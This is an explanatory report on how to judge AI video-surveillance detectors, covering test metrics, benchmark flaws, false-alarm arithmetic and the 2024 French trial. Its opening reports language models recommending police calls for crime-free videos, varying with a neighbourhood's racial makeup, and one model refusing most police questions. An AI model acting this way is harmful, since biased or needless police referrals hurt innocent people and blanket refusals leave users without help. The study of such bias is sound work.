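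Gemini never answered yes to the crime question, while GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of cases and Claude in 12.3%. But Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question in about 80% of cases, and recommended a call in 20% of the cases where it did answer. In one video, a person waited at a door and looked through some papers. GPT-4 found no crime but recommended calling the police because the papers might have been stolen mail.

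Among the videos without a crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of the cases it answered, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. In neighbourhoods where white residents were not the majority, Claude recommended calling the police about equally often for videos with a crime (45.4%) and without one (45.1%).

Jain and colleagues then estimated the effect of each feature of a video while holding the others constant. Filming at night raised the chance that a model would recommend a call by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4 and Gemini were also less likely to recommend a call in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the prompt did not mention the location. The estimates imply that, compared with a neighbourhood with 30% white residents, one with 70% would have a rate about 13 points lower for GPT-4 and 6 points lower for Gemini. The effect for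 Claude was smaller and could be due to chance.

The neighbourhood result needs some caution. GPT-4's figure comes from only 257 videos because the model refused to answer for others. A plain comparison of videos without a crime showed similar rates in both kinds of neighbourhood, and Gemini flagged real crimes more often in mostly white ones (64.7% against 51.8%). The researchers did not find that darker skin made a recommendation more likely. The features they measured explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in the answers, leaving most of it unexplained.

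*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven newer language models assign priorities to written emergency calls and varied the description of the person involved. The description made little difference when the call reported violence in progress. It had about 14 times as much effect on average in calls without a clear threat, such as those about loitering or abandoned property. An operator would also be most tempted to type a vague question about scenes like these, but the audit did not test whether the models would judge them the same way on video.

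## Reading a detector's scores on test footage

Suppliers and researchers often describe a detector with a single number, such as "95% accurate" or "a ROC-AUC of 0.90". Its meaning for an operator depends on the footage the testers chose, what they counted and the threshold they set.

### Accuracy when events are rare

As in the invented platform test, software that never raises an alarm can score higher on accuracy than a detector that finds most of the falls. If 10 of 200 clips show a fall, never raising an alarm is correct for 190 clips, an accuracy of 95%. A detector that finds 8 of the 10 falls and wrongly flags 12 other clips is correct for 8 + 178 = 186, an accuracy of 93%.

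Software that never reports an event has higher accuracy when the event is rarer. If a camera films one fall a month and the software labels every ten-second clip "no fall", it is correct for 99.9996% of the clips.

Some testers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of event-free clips labelled correctly. On this measure, the silent software scores 50% and its competitor 87%. That ranking is sensible, but the competitor still flags 6.3% of event-free clips, which would mean about 550 false alarms a day on one camera.

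### Equal ROC-AUC, very different alarms

A detector can't get a high ROC-AUC by never raising an alarm, but the metric averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90. Detector A scores 80% of events above every event-free clip and the rest at random. Detector B ranks every event at random among the top-scoring fifth of event-free clips.

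| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

With ten-second clips, even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about nine false alarms a day per camera, or about 860 from 100 cameras. The relevant row for an operator is therefore the top one, where A is useful and B detects almost nothing.

Real detectors show a milder version of this. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared published methods on MSAD, a collection of 720 web videos. UR-DMU and VadCLIP both had a ROC-AUC of 0.878, but their average precision was 0.697 and 0.597 respectively.

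Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The curve reveals differences that ROC-AUC hides, because precision compares false alarms with correct alarms, while ROC-AUC compares them with the huge number of event-free frames. But average precision depends on the base rate, the share of frames that contain events. Random guessing scored 0.075 on UCF-Crime and 0.231 on XD-Violence in Liu and colleagues' tests, because events fill more of the XD-Violence footage. A supplier can therefore raise average precision without changing the software, by testing on footage with more events in it.

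The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false positive rate are the same. The best of the three detectors that Rashvand and colleagues tested on ShanghaiTech had an equal error rate of 21.8% and a ROC-AUC of 0.866. At that threshold the detector misses 22% of abnormal frames and flags 22% of normal ones, or about 13 minutes of every hour of normal footage. In Rashidi's audit, the equal error rate was 35% on ShanghaiTech and 50%, the same as guessing, on a different dataset. The equal error rate is useful for ranking detectors, but hardly anyone would run a camera at that threshold.

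### Counting frames or counting events

Suppose test footage contains one person lying on the ground for five minutes and ten punches of one second each. At 25 frames a second, the person on the ground takes up 7,500 frames and the punches 250. Software that detects only the person on the ground has a recall of 97% by frame and 9% by event. Software that detects only the punches has a recall of 3% by frame and 91% by event.

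Frame scores can hide a missed event even when events are equally long. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (2016) gives the example of two events lasting two frames each. One detector finds both frames of the first event and misses the second, while another finds one frame of each. Both have a frame recall of 50%.

Event scoring requires a rule for when a detection matches an event. When Rashvand and colleagues required the two to overlap for at least a fifth of the time covered by either, a detector called STG-NF found 64% of the events in HuVAD. When they required half, the same output counted as finding 24%. The stricter rule suits someone who wants to cut out the right piece of video, but it suits an operator much less. A two-second alarm at the start of a 30-second fight covers only 7% of the fight, so it fails even the looser rule, although it would be enough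 to send a patrol.

The event figures for NWPU Campus, where fewer than one detection in ten was correct, can also be used to estimate the workload from false detections. At the looser rule, STG-NF found 57% of the 137 events, which implies roughly 740 false detections in about 4.3 hours of test footage (at 25 frames a second), or more than 170 an hour. Rashvand and colleagues stress the contrast between this precision and a frame ROC-AUC of 0.617. The contrast is a little unfair, since guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 but a far lower precision, and 0.617 was already a poor score. But the hourly rate of false detections can't be calculated from the ROC-AUC.

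The usual metrics also don't measure delay. Liu and colleagues rearranged VadCLIP's scores for UCF-Crime within each event so that the highest came either first or last. ROC-AUC was 0.900 and average precision was 0.486 in both cases, although the second version would alert an operator only as the event was ending. Their own metric, which gives more weight to early detections, was 0.783 with the highest scores first and 0.675 with them last.

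### What NIST measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public tests that count errors in a way closer to how an operator experiences them. Its surveillance event detection evaluation began in 2008 and used airport footage, according to NIST's *TRECVid Surveillance Event Detection Evaluation Track*. In 2017, its tenth year, seven teams took part and there were seven events to detect.

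NIST combined misses and false alarms into one detection cost. It assumed that a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and 20 events happen every hour. Software that produces no output misses all 20, at a cost of 200 an hour. Software with a miss rate P and R false alarms an hour costs 200P + R. Dividing by the cost of no output gives the normalised detection cost rate:

```
cost = P + [cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss × events per hour)] × R
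     = P + 0.005 × R
```

TRECVID's workshop slides, *Surveillance Event Detection* (2012), give the example of an hour in which the software misses two of four events and raises one false alarm, for a detection cost of 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. A perfect system has a cost of 0. A cost of 1 is no better than switching the software off, and false alarms can push the cost above 1.

Early systems had trouble getting their costs below 1. *Multimodal Approach for Video Surveillance Indexing and Retrieval* (2013) reports two sets of costs for one system on the 2009 data. In the better set, the costs at the system's own thresholds were 1.025 for embracing, 1.056 for putting down an object and 1.016 for running. The best possible thresholds, chosen afterwards, lowered them only to 0.95 to 0.96.

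A buyer can reuse the formula but should replace the constants. NIST's constants count one miss as ten false alarms. On a platform with one trespasser a week, a detector that caught every trespasser but raised ten false alarms a week would therefore score no better than one that never raised an alarm. If the operator would accept 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss, the break-even point rises to 1,000 false alarms a week, or about six an hour.

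In 2018 NIST started a new series of evaluations, Activities in Extended Video (ActEV). In recent rounds, its main measure has been the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per minute of video, or six an hour. The scorers set the threshold separately for each activity and then average the miss rates. Software that detects 20 activities may therefore raise up to 120 false alarms an hour on one camera and still be within the limit for each activity.

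*TRECVID 2024* (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the latest round, held in 2024, for 20 activities in 16 hours of video. The best of three teams, from Hangzhou Dianzi University, missed 76.9% of activities when it had to give only the time of each, and 82.3% when it also had to mark where each happened in the picture. The next team missed 77.7% and 83.3%. All three did best on vehicle activities, such as a car turning, and worse on people acting alone or handling objects. The 20 activities include sitting down, opening a door and texting, but no crimes or emergencies. Over 100 actors took part in the recordings, which were made at a training centre. TREC, the NIST conference that hosted the round, had ten tracks in 2025, none of them on activity detection (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

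An older NIST results page gives figures by activity for one system in the 2019 round, not necessarily the best one. Each figure is the miss rate averaged over the range where false alarms take up 0 to 20% of the time.

| Activity (2019) | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Riding | 16% |
| Pulling | 28% |
| Opening a car boot | 33% |
| Talking | 51% |
| Texting on a phone | 67% |
| Opening a door | 70% |
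| Carrying | 75% |
| Leaving (a vehicle or building) | 75% |

The detector scored poorly on small hand movements and brief actions, which fits the problems with distance and short events that other tests have found. But it missed carrying, which can last a while, as often as any other action.

Miss rates from 2020 can't be compared with those from 2024. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a test with ten teams and 37 activities, in which the best system's average miss rate was 37%. The rise to 77% four years later doesn't mean that software got worse, because NIST had changed how it measured false alarms. In 2019 and 2020 it measured them by the time they took up, and developers learned to chop their detections into many tiny pieces, which took up little time. The top systems produced too many pieces for evaluators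 to review. NIST then switched to counting each false alarm, so every false piece counted against the system.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Test labels contain errors too. Liu and colleagues asked new annotators to mark when events begin and end in three collections, giving each collection four independent sets of labels. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.64 for MSAD and 0.68 for XD-Violence. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event started but agreed less on when it ended, because only some included the aftermath. In UCF-Crime, the typical spread between annotators was half a second for the start and 5.8 seconds for the end.

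At least 30% of the UCF-Crime videos labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary looked normal to the new annotators. A viewer can't tell from the video whether someone taking a T-shirt off a shelf is a thief or a shop assistant. The choice of labels also changes which method scores higher. On the original labels, with those three classes left out, GlanceVAD had a ROC-AUC of 0.937 and CLIP-TSA had 0.900. Averaged over all four sets of labels, CLIP-TSA scored higher, with 0.913 to GlanceVAD's 0.906.

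Software can also do well on a test collection by recognising places. Liu and colleagues showed this by rearranging ShanghaiTech. They trained a method called PEL on six camera views that showed only normal behaviour and four that showed only abnormal behaviour. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.946 on three new views but only 0.164 on the original ten views with the roles swapped, which means it usually scored harmless footage higher than abnormal footage.

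That experiment is deliberately extreme, but UCF-Crime has a similar weakness because its normal and crime videos mostly come from different places. To test for this, Liu and colleagues used a video generator to make 100 harmless scenes from still frames of the crime training videos. At a threshold of 0.5, UR-DMU wrongly flagged 1.1% of normal frames in the ordinary test and 18.0% in the generated videos. PEL's rates were 0.5% and 56.2%. Some of the increase may come from oddities in the generated videos, though the ranking of methods also changed a great deal.

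A simpler check, which needs no new footage, is to recalculate ROC-AUC using only pairs of frames from the same video. The usual calculation compares event frames with normal frames from any video, but an operator needs the event to stand out from the same camera's other footage. In Abdulaziz and Bondarev's recalculation, VadCLIP's score fell from 87.8% to 67.6%, and GS-MoE's from 91.6% to 86.8%.

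One study tested whether the differences between methods were larger than chance would produce. The researchers drew 290 videos at random from the 290 in the UCF-Crime test set, allowing repeats, scored two methods on the same draw, and did this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences included zero, they treated the pair as undecided. Among six methods built on the same video features, all 15 pairs were undecided on ROC-AUC, the usual measure. Papers regularly announce improvements of 0.4 to 0.5 points, but no gap of that size could be distinguished from chance in this test, so a buyer can ignore such gaps.

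Outsiders can't check a supplier's unpublished test. The supplier may have chosen the clips, tuned the threshold on them, or filmed them with the same cameras that provided the training footage. Public rankings also need care. NIST ran the software itself on hidden footage for its 2020 test, but in the 2024 round teams downloaded the test videos, which had been the same since 2022, and ran their software on their own machines. They had to promise not to look at the videos. Under the rules of NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge*, they also may not advertise their ranking or claim NIST's endorsement, so a brochure that does either is a bad sign.

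### What to ask the supplier for

- The number of real events in the test, the hours of event-free footage, and the number of cameras. If the software caught all of 20 events, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.
- Events missed and false alarms per camera per hour, both at the same threshold, and the same pair of figures at a stricter and a looser one.
- These figures for each behaviour separately. An average can hide a behaviour that the software hardly ever detects.
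- The written definition of the event, the rule for matching an alarm to it, and how often two people agreed when they labelled the footage.
- The time from the start of an event to the alarm, including the slowest cases.
- Precision, together with the share of the test footage that showed events.
- Whether any test camera, place or actor also appeared in the training footage, and whether the supplier fixed the threshold before seeing the test results.
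- If the supplier quotes ROC-AUC, the recall at the false positive rate the control room can tolerate, and the ROC-AUC within single cameras.
- Who ran the test, when, on which version of the software, and whether the buyer may have the raw list of alarms and events.

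## Estimating false alarms and misses on one's own cameras

Even if a supplier answers all of those questions honestly, the answers describe the supplier's footage, so the buyer still can't be sure how well the system will work on their cameras. Recall and the false positive rate may carry over to a new site as a first guess, but precision won't, because it depends on the base rate at the buyer's cameras.

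### Precision across 300 cameras

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N judgements, the software raises N × b × r correct alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. N cancels, which leaves:

```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

Suppose a rail operator has 300 cameras, and the software classifies the video from each one as containing an event or not every ten seconds. That makes 8,640 judgements a day per camera and 2,592,000 across all cameras. If ten of these judgements cover a real event, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the software raises 9 correct alarms a day and about 2,592 false ones. Precision is 9 / 2,601, or about 0.35%, so the operator reviews about 289 alarms for each event detected.

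Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be 0.38% even if the software caught all ten events. For half the alarms to be correct, false alarms would have to fall to nine a day. That is a false positive rate of about 3.5 in a million, nearly 300 times lower. Each camera would then raise one false alarm every 33 days.

The same software would look excellent on test footage. In the four datasets that Rashidi used, between 5.9% and 82% of the test frames were abnormal. At 5.9%, software with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98%.

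Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that people in that field still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate must be to count as low.

A system can still flag many innocent people even if, as its supplier may say, it raises an alarm only when many signs coincide. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows this with an example of 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing. The chance of showing 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who shows at least 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, because there are so many ways to pick 15.

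### Errors that come in runs

The camera example treats the judgements, made every ten seconds, as independent. The average of 2,592 false alarms a day holds even without that assumption, as long as 0.1% of the event-free judgements are wrong. But independent errors would keep the daily count between about 2,490 and 2,690 on 95% of days, and real camera networks vary more than that. Before the Paris Olympics, technicians calibrated the cameras in fine weather. Heavy rain at the start of the Games then impaired some of the detection, and operators had to switch off some cameras for a while, according to the Comité d'évaluation. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, branches moving in the wind set off false intrusion alarms, and such movement can last all afternoon.

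For a fixed average rate, this kind of dependence normally lowers the chance of at least one false alert, although Pollanen writes the opposite. If a system averages one false alarm a day and the errors are independent, 63% of days will have at least one. If it instead produces ten on the one day in ten when it rains, 90% of days will have none.

Because errors come in runs, grouping them also reduces the number of alarms. If every false judgement belongs to a run of 60 lasting ten minutes, and the software sends one alarm per run, the 2,592 false judgements produce 43 alarms. Suppose, separately, that raising the threshold cuts false judgements to a tenth and recall from 90% to 70%. The table combines these invented figures and assumes that the higher threshold does not change the length of the runs.

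| Setting | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm per positive judgement | 9 | 2,592 | 0.35% |
| One alarm per run | 9 | 43 | 17% |
| Higher threshold | 7 | 259 | 2.6% |
| Higher threshold, one alarm per run | 7 | 4.3 | 62% |

The last row has by far the highest precision, but its software misses three events in ten instead of one in ten. Cannes raised its threshold after the 2024 film festival to lighten the officers' work, and the officers welcomed the change. A town that raises its threshold without counting misses can't tell how many more events it misses as a result.

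If the errors were scattered at random, merging them would achieve almost nothing, because false judgements would rarely occur in a row. Waiting for two positive judgements in a row, much as the Bucharest fire detector waits for several frames, would then leave 2.6 false alarms a day across the network. Recall would drop to 81% if each judgement had an independent 90% chance of catching the event. A moving branch, like a steady orange lamp, would still pass that test, so a buyer should look at when the false alarms occur on each camera before choosing a remedy.

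### How much quiet footage a test needs

The false positive rate in these calculations has to come from the buyer's own cameras, and a short test can't show that it is low. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) reports a camera-tampering detector that raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of public footage. The paper concludes only that the true rate is probably below 0.33 an hour, or 7.9 per camera per day. At that upper limit, 300 cameras would raise nearly 2,400 false alarms a day.

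If false alarms occur independently and a test should produce m of them on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 3. If a test produces no false alarms, an average above 3 is therefore implausible, and the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the hours tested.

The buyer needs 100 camera-days without a false alarm to show that 300 cameras will together raise fewer than nine a day. All 300 cameras could record that much footage in eight hours, but eight dry daytime hours would include no headlights, rain or last trains. The same amount of footage spread over several weeks would be much better evidence.

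### Staging events

The most direct way to look for misses is to stage events. A member of staff walks into the forbidden zone or leaves a suitcase on the concourse, and a colleague records whether the system raises an alarm.

*The i-LIDS User Guide* (UK Home Office, 2011) set out rules for scoring such a test on recorded footage, in which people acted out some of the events. Software had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm, and any alarm after that counted as false. Testers counted at most one false alarm every five seconds. They ignored the first five minutes of every sequence and kept the evaluation footage secret from manufacturers. The government stopped distributing the test footage in 2014 and has since withdrawn the guide (*Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*, web page). A buyer can still use these rules and adjust the time limit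 to suit the event.

The Home Office also combined recall r and precision p into one score, (1 + α) × r × p / (r + α × p). A higher α gives recall more weight, and the Home Office used one for software that only triggers a recording for later review, where false alarms matter less. Its specimen application form has a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.80 and an α of 0.55, which give a score of 0.59. Because the score includes precision, it also depends on how many events the actors performed.

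Suppose the staff stage 30 events and the software catches them all. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. So 30 out of 30 shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. Stronger claims need many more events:

| To show that the miss rate is probably below | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
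| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With three misses in 30, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true one could plausibly be as high as 24%.

These estimates hold only if the staged events are a fair sample of the real ones. Thirty walks past the same camera by the same technician at noon are closer to one test than to thirty. The staff should vary the camera, the hour, the weather, the clothing and the size of the crowd, and include awkward cases. Each condition also needs enough events. If 10 of the 30 took place at night and the software caught all 10, the miss rate at night could still be 26%. Actors also tend to be easier to detect than real offenders, as the robbery prototype's results suggested.

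### Watching a sample of the footage

To estimate false alarms and misses from real events, people can watch a sample of footage from start to finish, without seeing the alarms, and write down every event that meets the written definition. Someone else then compares their list with the alarm log.

This takes many hours of viewing when events are rare. The 300 cameras record 7,200 hours of video a day, containing ten events, so viewers would have to watch 720 hours on average to see one. Seeing thirty would take 21,600 hours, which is more than 13 years of work for one person watching at normal speed.

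Checking only footage that raised no alarm still gives a poor estimate of misses. If a viewer examines 1,000 of these ten-second clips at random and finds no event, the share of all such clips that contain one is probably below 0.3%. But the software leaves about 2.6 million clips a day without an alarm, so there could be about 7,800 missed events a day.

It makes more sense to watch the cameras and hours where events are common. If six of the ten daily events happen on the same ten cameras between 5 pm and 9 pm, 40 hours of viewing should turn up those six. The recall from this sample applies only to those cameras and hours, so viewers need a separate, sparser sample from the rest. For behaviour that happens many times a day, such as crowding at a station entrance, an ordinary random sample is practical.

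### Comparing two independent observers

Viewers miss events too. If they overlook half of them, a test that treats their list as the truth will leave out that half. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, and they solve it by comparing two incomplete counts, a method called capture-recapture.

Suppose that over some months the software finds 40 real events, people find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different events. If the people's 30 are a fair sample of all the events, the software's recall is about 20 / 30, or 67%. Its 40 events are then about 67% of the total, so about 60 events took place, about ten of which are on neither list.

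Estimates from small counts are quite uncertain. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two registers of patients, gives a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, along with a margin of error. With these counts, the corrected formula gives an estimate of 59.5 events, with a range of about 50 to 70, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 80%.

The bigger problem is that the software and the viewers may miss the same events. Suppose another 30 people crossed the tracks in a dark corner where neither could detect them. The three counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimated recall would still be 67%. But 90 events would have taken place, so the true recall would be 44%. The estimate is too high whenever events that are hard for the software to detect are also hard for people to see, as one should expect if both depend on the same blurred picture.

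A capture-recapture estimate can be wrong without anything in the result showing it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on computer logs for which the true number of actions was known. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of them could not see. The 95% interval then contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, yet it was barely wider than it had been without the extra loss. In a separate experiment on live software, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs when the sources included a record of the final result, but in only 10 of 277 when just the two activity logs were available.

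Platform staff, train drivers and emergency calls are a better check on a camera than a second person watching the same video, because they fail for different reasons than the camera does. Their reports have to be independent of the alarms, though. If an operator fills in an incident sheet because an alarm arrived, the sheet only repeats the alarm. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in medicine, where the doctor who codes a case in the hospital database often also reports it to the other register. The review recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether they depend on each other.

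Careless matching causes an error in the other direction. If a clerk overlooks five matches between the incident sheets and the software's detections, the overlap falls from 20 to 15. The estimated total rises to 80 and estimated recall drops to 50%, although the software's detections have not changed.

### What the French trial left unmeasured

During the 2024 French trial, the Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage abandoned objects, fires and intrusions to test whether the software would detect them.

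The Paris police ran no checks of this kind on their own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, during the Paralympics, the software detected two police patrols that had entered the zone. The police checked whether it had missed any others only when the committee asked, and found that there had been only those two. The software had therefore missed none, but two detections out of two are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. The explanation for the missing tests was a lack of time and resources. The committee accepted this for crowd movements, which are hard to stage, but was less convinced for other events.

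SNCF compared the software's record with the incident sheets sent to its command post. It found no incident on the sheets that matched the behaviours, cameras and times in the trial, so the comparison can't be used to measure the software's recall.

SNCF also looked at the crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, which none of the cameras configured to detect crowding were positioned to see. A test of the software would leave out this incident because no camera running the software filmed it, even though the station had a dangerous crowd and no alarm. A buyer therefore also needs to know what share of events happen in view of a configured camera. If that share is two thirds and the software detects 90% of those events, the control room will get an alarm for 60% of all events.

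## Running a field trial: results from France, Britain, Germany and shops

A field trial gives the buyer counts from real cameras, but their meaning depends on what the staff agreed to record. In the French trial of 2024, each of the four operators developed its own indicators, so comparing their figures requires some care.

### Eight hundred cameras and little time to prepare

Between 19 April and the end of December 2024, the Paris police, RATP, SNCF and the town of Cannes used the software on 33 occasions, including concerts, football matches and the Olympic and Paralympic Games, and covered about 70 places. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the police used up to 190 cameras at a time, RATP and SNCF up to 300 each, and Cannes 17, or about 800 in all.

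The Interior Ministry chose the suppliers for all users. A national laboratory tested five products on footage the ministry had prepared, and price made up 40% of the marks. Wintics won the contracts for both the Paris region and public transport, so the police, RATP and SNCF all used the same product. Cannes used one from Videtics, and nobody tried the third winner's software. The committee regretted this and found that results on real cameras differed from those in the laboratory. By January 2025 the ministry had committed about €886,000, including €385,000 for RATP and €41,000 for Cannes.

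To calibrate each camera, technicians first chose which of the permitted behaviours it should detect, drew the zones and set the thresholds. They then ran the software on live video without acting on its alarms, and corrected the settings. A ministry official had to supervise this work, which limited the time available. Cannes had four days of calibration before its film festival. RATP had ten days before the Olympics and none before the Paralympics. SNCF spent nearly two weeks on its first calibrations and less on stations it had already set up. Wintics had to step in two to six times for each of SNCF's six calibrations.

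Operators could find some settings only once the crowd had arrived. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, a police operator needed several attempts to reach workable thresholds. The law allowed the software only for securing particular events, many of which lasted a few days at most, so operators often had little time to use a good setting after finding it. The committee saw results improve over the year and attributed this to better settings and more practised staff, since the software did not learn from the footage it processed. To learn what a system can do, a buyer should therefore run the trial in one place for months and report the first weeks separately.

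### What the four operators counted

A dash in the table means that the committee's written summary has no figure.

| Operator and period | Behaviour | Alarms | False | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 1,222 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 305 | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 42 | 2 |
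| SNCF, Olympics | Intrusion | 714 | – | – | – |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 102 | 21 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Crowd density | 5 | 0 | 5 | – |
| SNCF, six occasions | Intrusion | 893 | 233 (26%) | 660 | – |
| SNCF, six occasions | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 (67%) | 206 | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) | 359 | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 0 | 21 | – |
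| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Cannes, film festival | All | 37,194 | unknown | unknown | none needed an officer |

The figures in the last column count different things. RATP counted the alarms that its checkers passed on to the security control room, while SNCF counted objects that it thought worth checking. The Paris police counted alarms after which the command room took some action, and recorded 55 across all four behaviours. The difference between RATP's 2 relevant objects and SNCF's 21 may therefore come from the definitions as much as from the stations.

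RATP's figures are the most complete. Its software raised 2,085 alarms during the Olympics, of which 14 were relevant, or one in 149. Even without any false alarms, the checkers would have received 1,569 correct ones to find the same 14. RATP says so few of the correct alarms were relevant because many security and event staff were already in its stations. The software also had to wait only 30 seconds between alarms, so some long events will have produced many of them.

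RATP had a modest 516 false alarms in 20 days, or about 26 a day from 300 video streams. The invented 300-camera network used earlier to illustrate the base rate made 2,592 false judgements a day, about 100 times as many. The comparison is loose, because RATP merged repeated alarms and not every camera looked for every behaviour. Still, RATP's result shows that a metro operator can get false alarms down to a number that a few people can check.

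That level might not hold if the system were extended to the whole network. If all of RATP's 14,000 cameras raised alarms at the same rate, the checkers would receive about 4,900 a day, or one every 18 seconds, and about 33 of them would be relevant. RATP chose its cameras to suit the Games, so cameras elsewhere on the network could raise fewer or more alarms.

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet used to the software. Their Paralympic figures leave out intrusions, although an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne led to the only intervention that the committee credits to the police system. Most of the 55 alarms that led to action must therefore have led to something less than sending officers to an incident. None of the operators counted misses systematically, so recall can't be calculated for any row of the table.

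### Two SNCF series that do not fit

SNCF reported 989 alarms during the Olympics (714 for intrusions, 270 for abandoned objects and 5 for crowd density) and said that more than 80% were correct. For that to be true, at least 792 must have been correct. Of these, 102 were for abandoned objects and 5 for crowd density, which leaves at least 685 for intrusions. But SNCF's summary of six occasions, covering 56 days, lists only 660 correct intrusion alarms in total.

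If the Olympics were one of those six occasions, the two figures can't both be right. At most 660 + 102 + 5 = 767 of the 989 alarms could then have been correct, or 78%. If all 233 false intrusion alarms had also come from the Olympics, the share would be 59%. SNCF may have meant the 80% to describe intrusions alone, or may have classified some alarms differently the second time. The published totals aren't enough to tell. The 26% false share from the longer series is the better figure for a buyer, since it was at least published with its own counts.

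SNCF's improvement should be interpreted with the same care. During 23 days of calibration before the Games, 437 of 662 alarms (66%) were false. In the 56 operational days, 43% of intrusion and abandoned-object alarms combined were false. Some of the fall will come from better settings, but the two periods did not involve the same stations or the same mix of behaviours. A higher proportion of intrusion alarms would lower the false share even if the software had not improved.

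### Why intrusion did better than abandoned objects

Detecting intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density all starts with finding people in a picture. Detection networks do this well because they are trained on a great many examples, and the remaining steps are geometric. A track bed or closed corridor is also normally empty, so it contains little that could be mistaken for a person.

An abandoned-object rule has to find an object and also establish that nobody is with it. If the software overlooks a suitcase's owner, it raises a false alarm that the operator has to check, whereas if it overlooks a person in an intrusion zone, it raises no alarm and the operator never learns of the miss. The same weakness therefore makes abandoned-object detection look bad without affecting the intrusion figures. The French counts show that intrusion alarms were more often correct, but they can't show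 how many intruders the software missed.

The timer doesn't prevent false alarms from furniture and puddles, because they don't move. Of SNCF's 168 false abandoned-object alarms, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and other effects of light.

The density test was easier than the table suggests, because operators often set the threshold so high that only extreme crowding counted. All five of SNCF's density alarms, from groups at station entrances, were correct, but five is too few to mean much. The wrong-way result is better evidence, since none of the 21 alarms was false, though the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 13%. The trial barely tested crowd movement, because RATP set the required speed so high that the software raised no alarm during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert.

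The remaining behaviours did badly enough that operators mostly stopped using them:

- **Falls.** The Paris police tried this during calibration and dropped it, because the software mistook any object of about the right size for a person on the ground. In Cannes it mistook the pavement for one. Even a perfect detector of people on the ground would have trouble telling a fall from somebody who lay down on purpose.
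- **Fire.** Both products confused flames with car headlights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and reflections off streets or fountains when the sun was low.
- **Weapons.** Only Cannes tested this. At the film festival, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could set off the alarm, and at later occasions bag straps and pushchairs did. Size is probably part of the problem. A pistol is about a tenth as long as a person is tall, so if the person takes up 100 pixels, the pistol takes up about ten.

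### Rain, darkness and the height of the camera

Calibration fixes the settings for the conditions on the day, but the station or the weather may change afterwards. At the Gare du Nord, rain at the start of the Olympics left puddles that the software classified as luggage, and staff had brought in extra furniture for the Games after calibration. At Vaires-sur-Marne, animals and insects set off false intrusion alarms, as did the branches.

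The software could work with infrared pictures, but the Paris police found it much less effective at night, when transport operators see most of the intrusions on their tracks. Intrusion was the behaviour that the software detected best, but a trial run only in the daytime would have given too good an impression of its performance.

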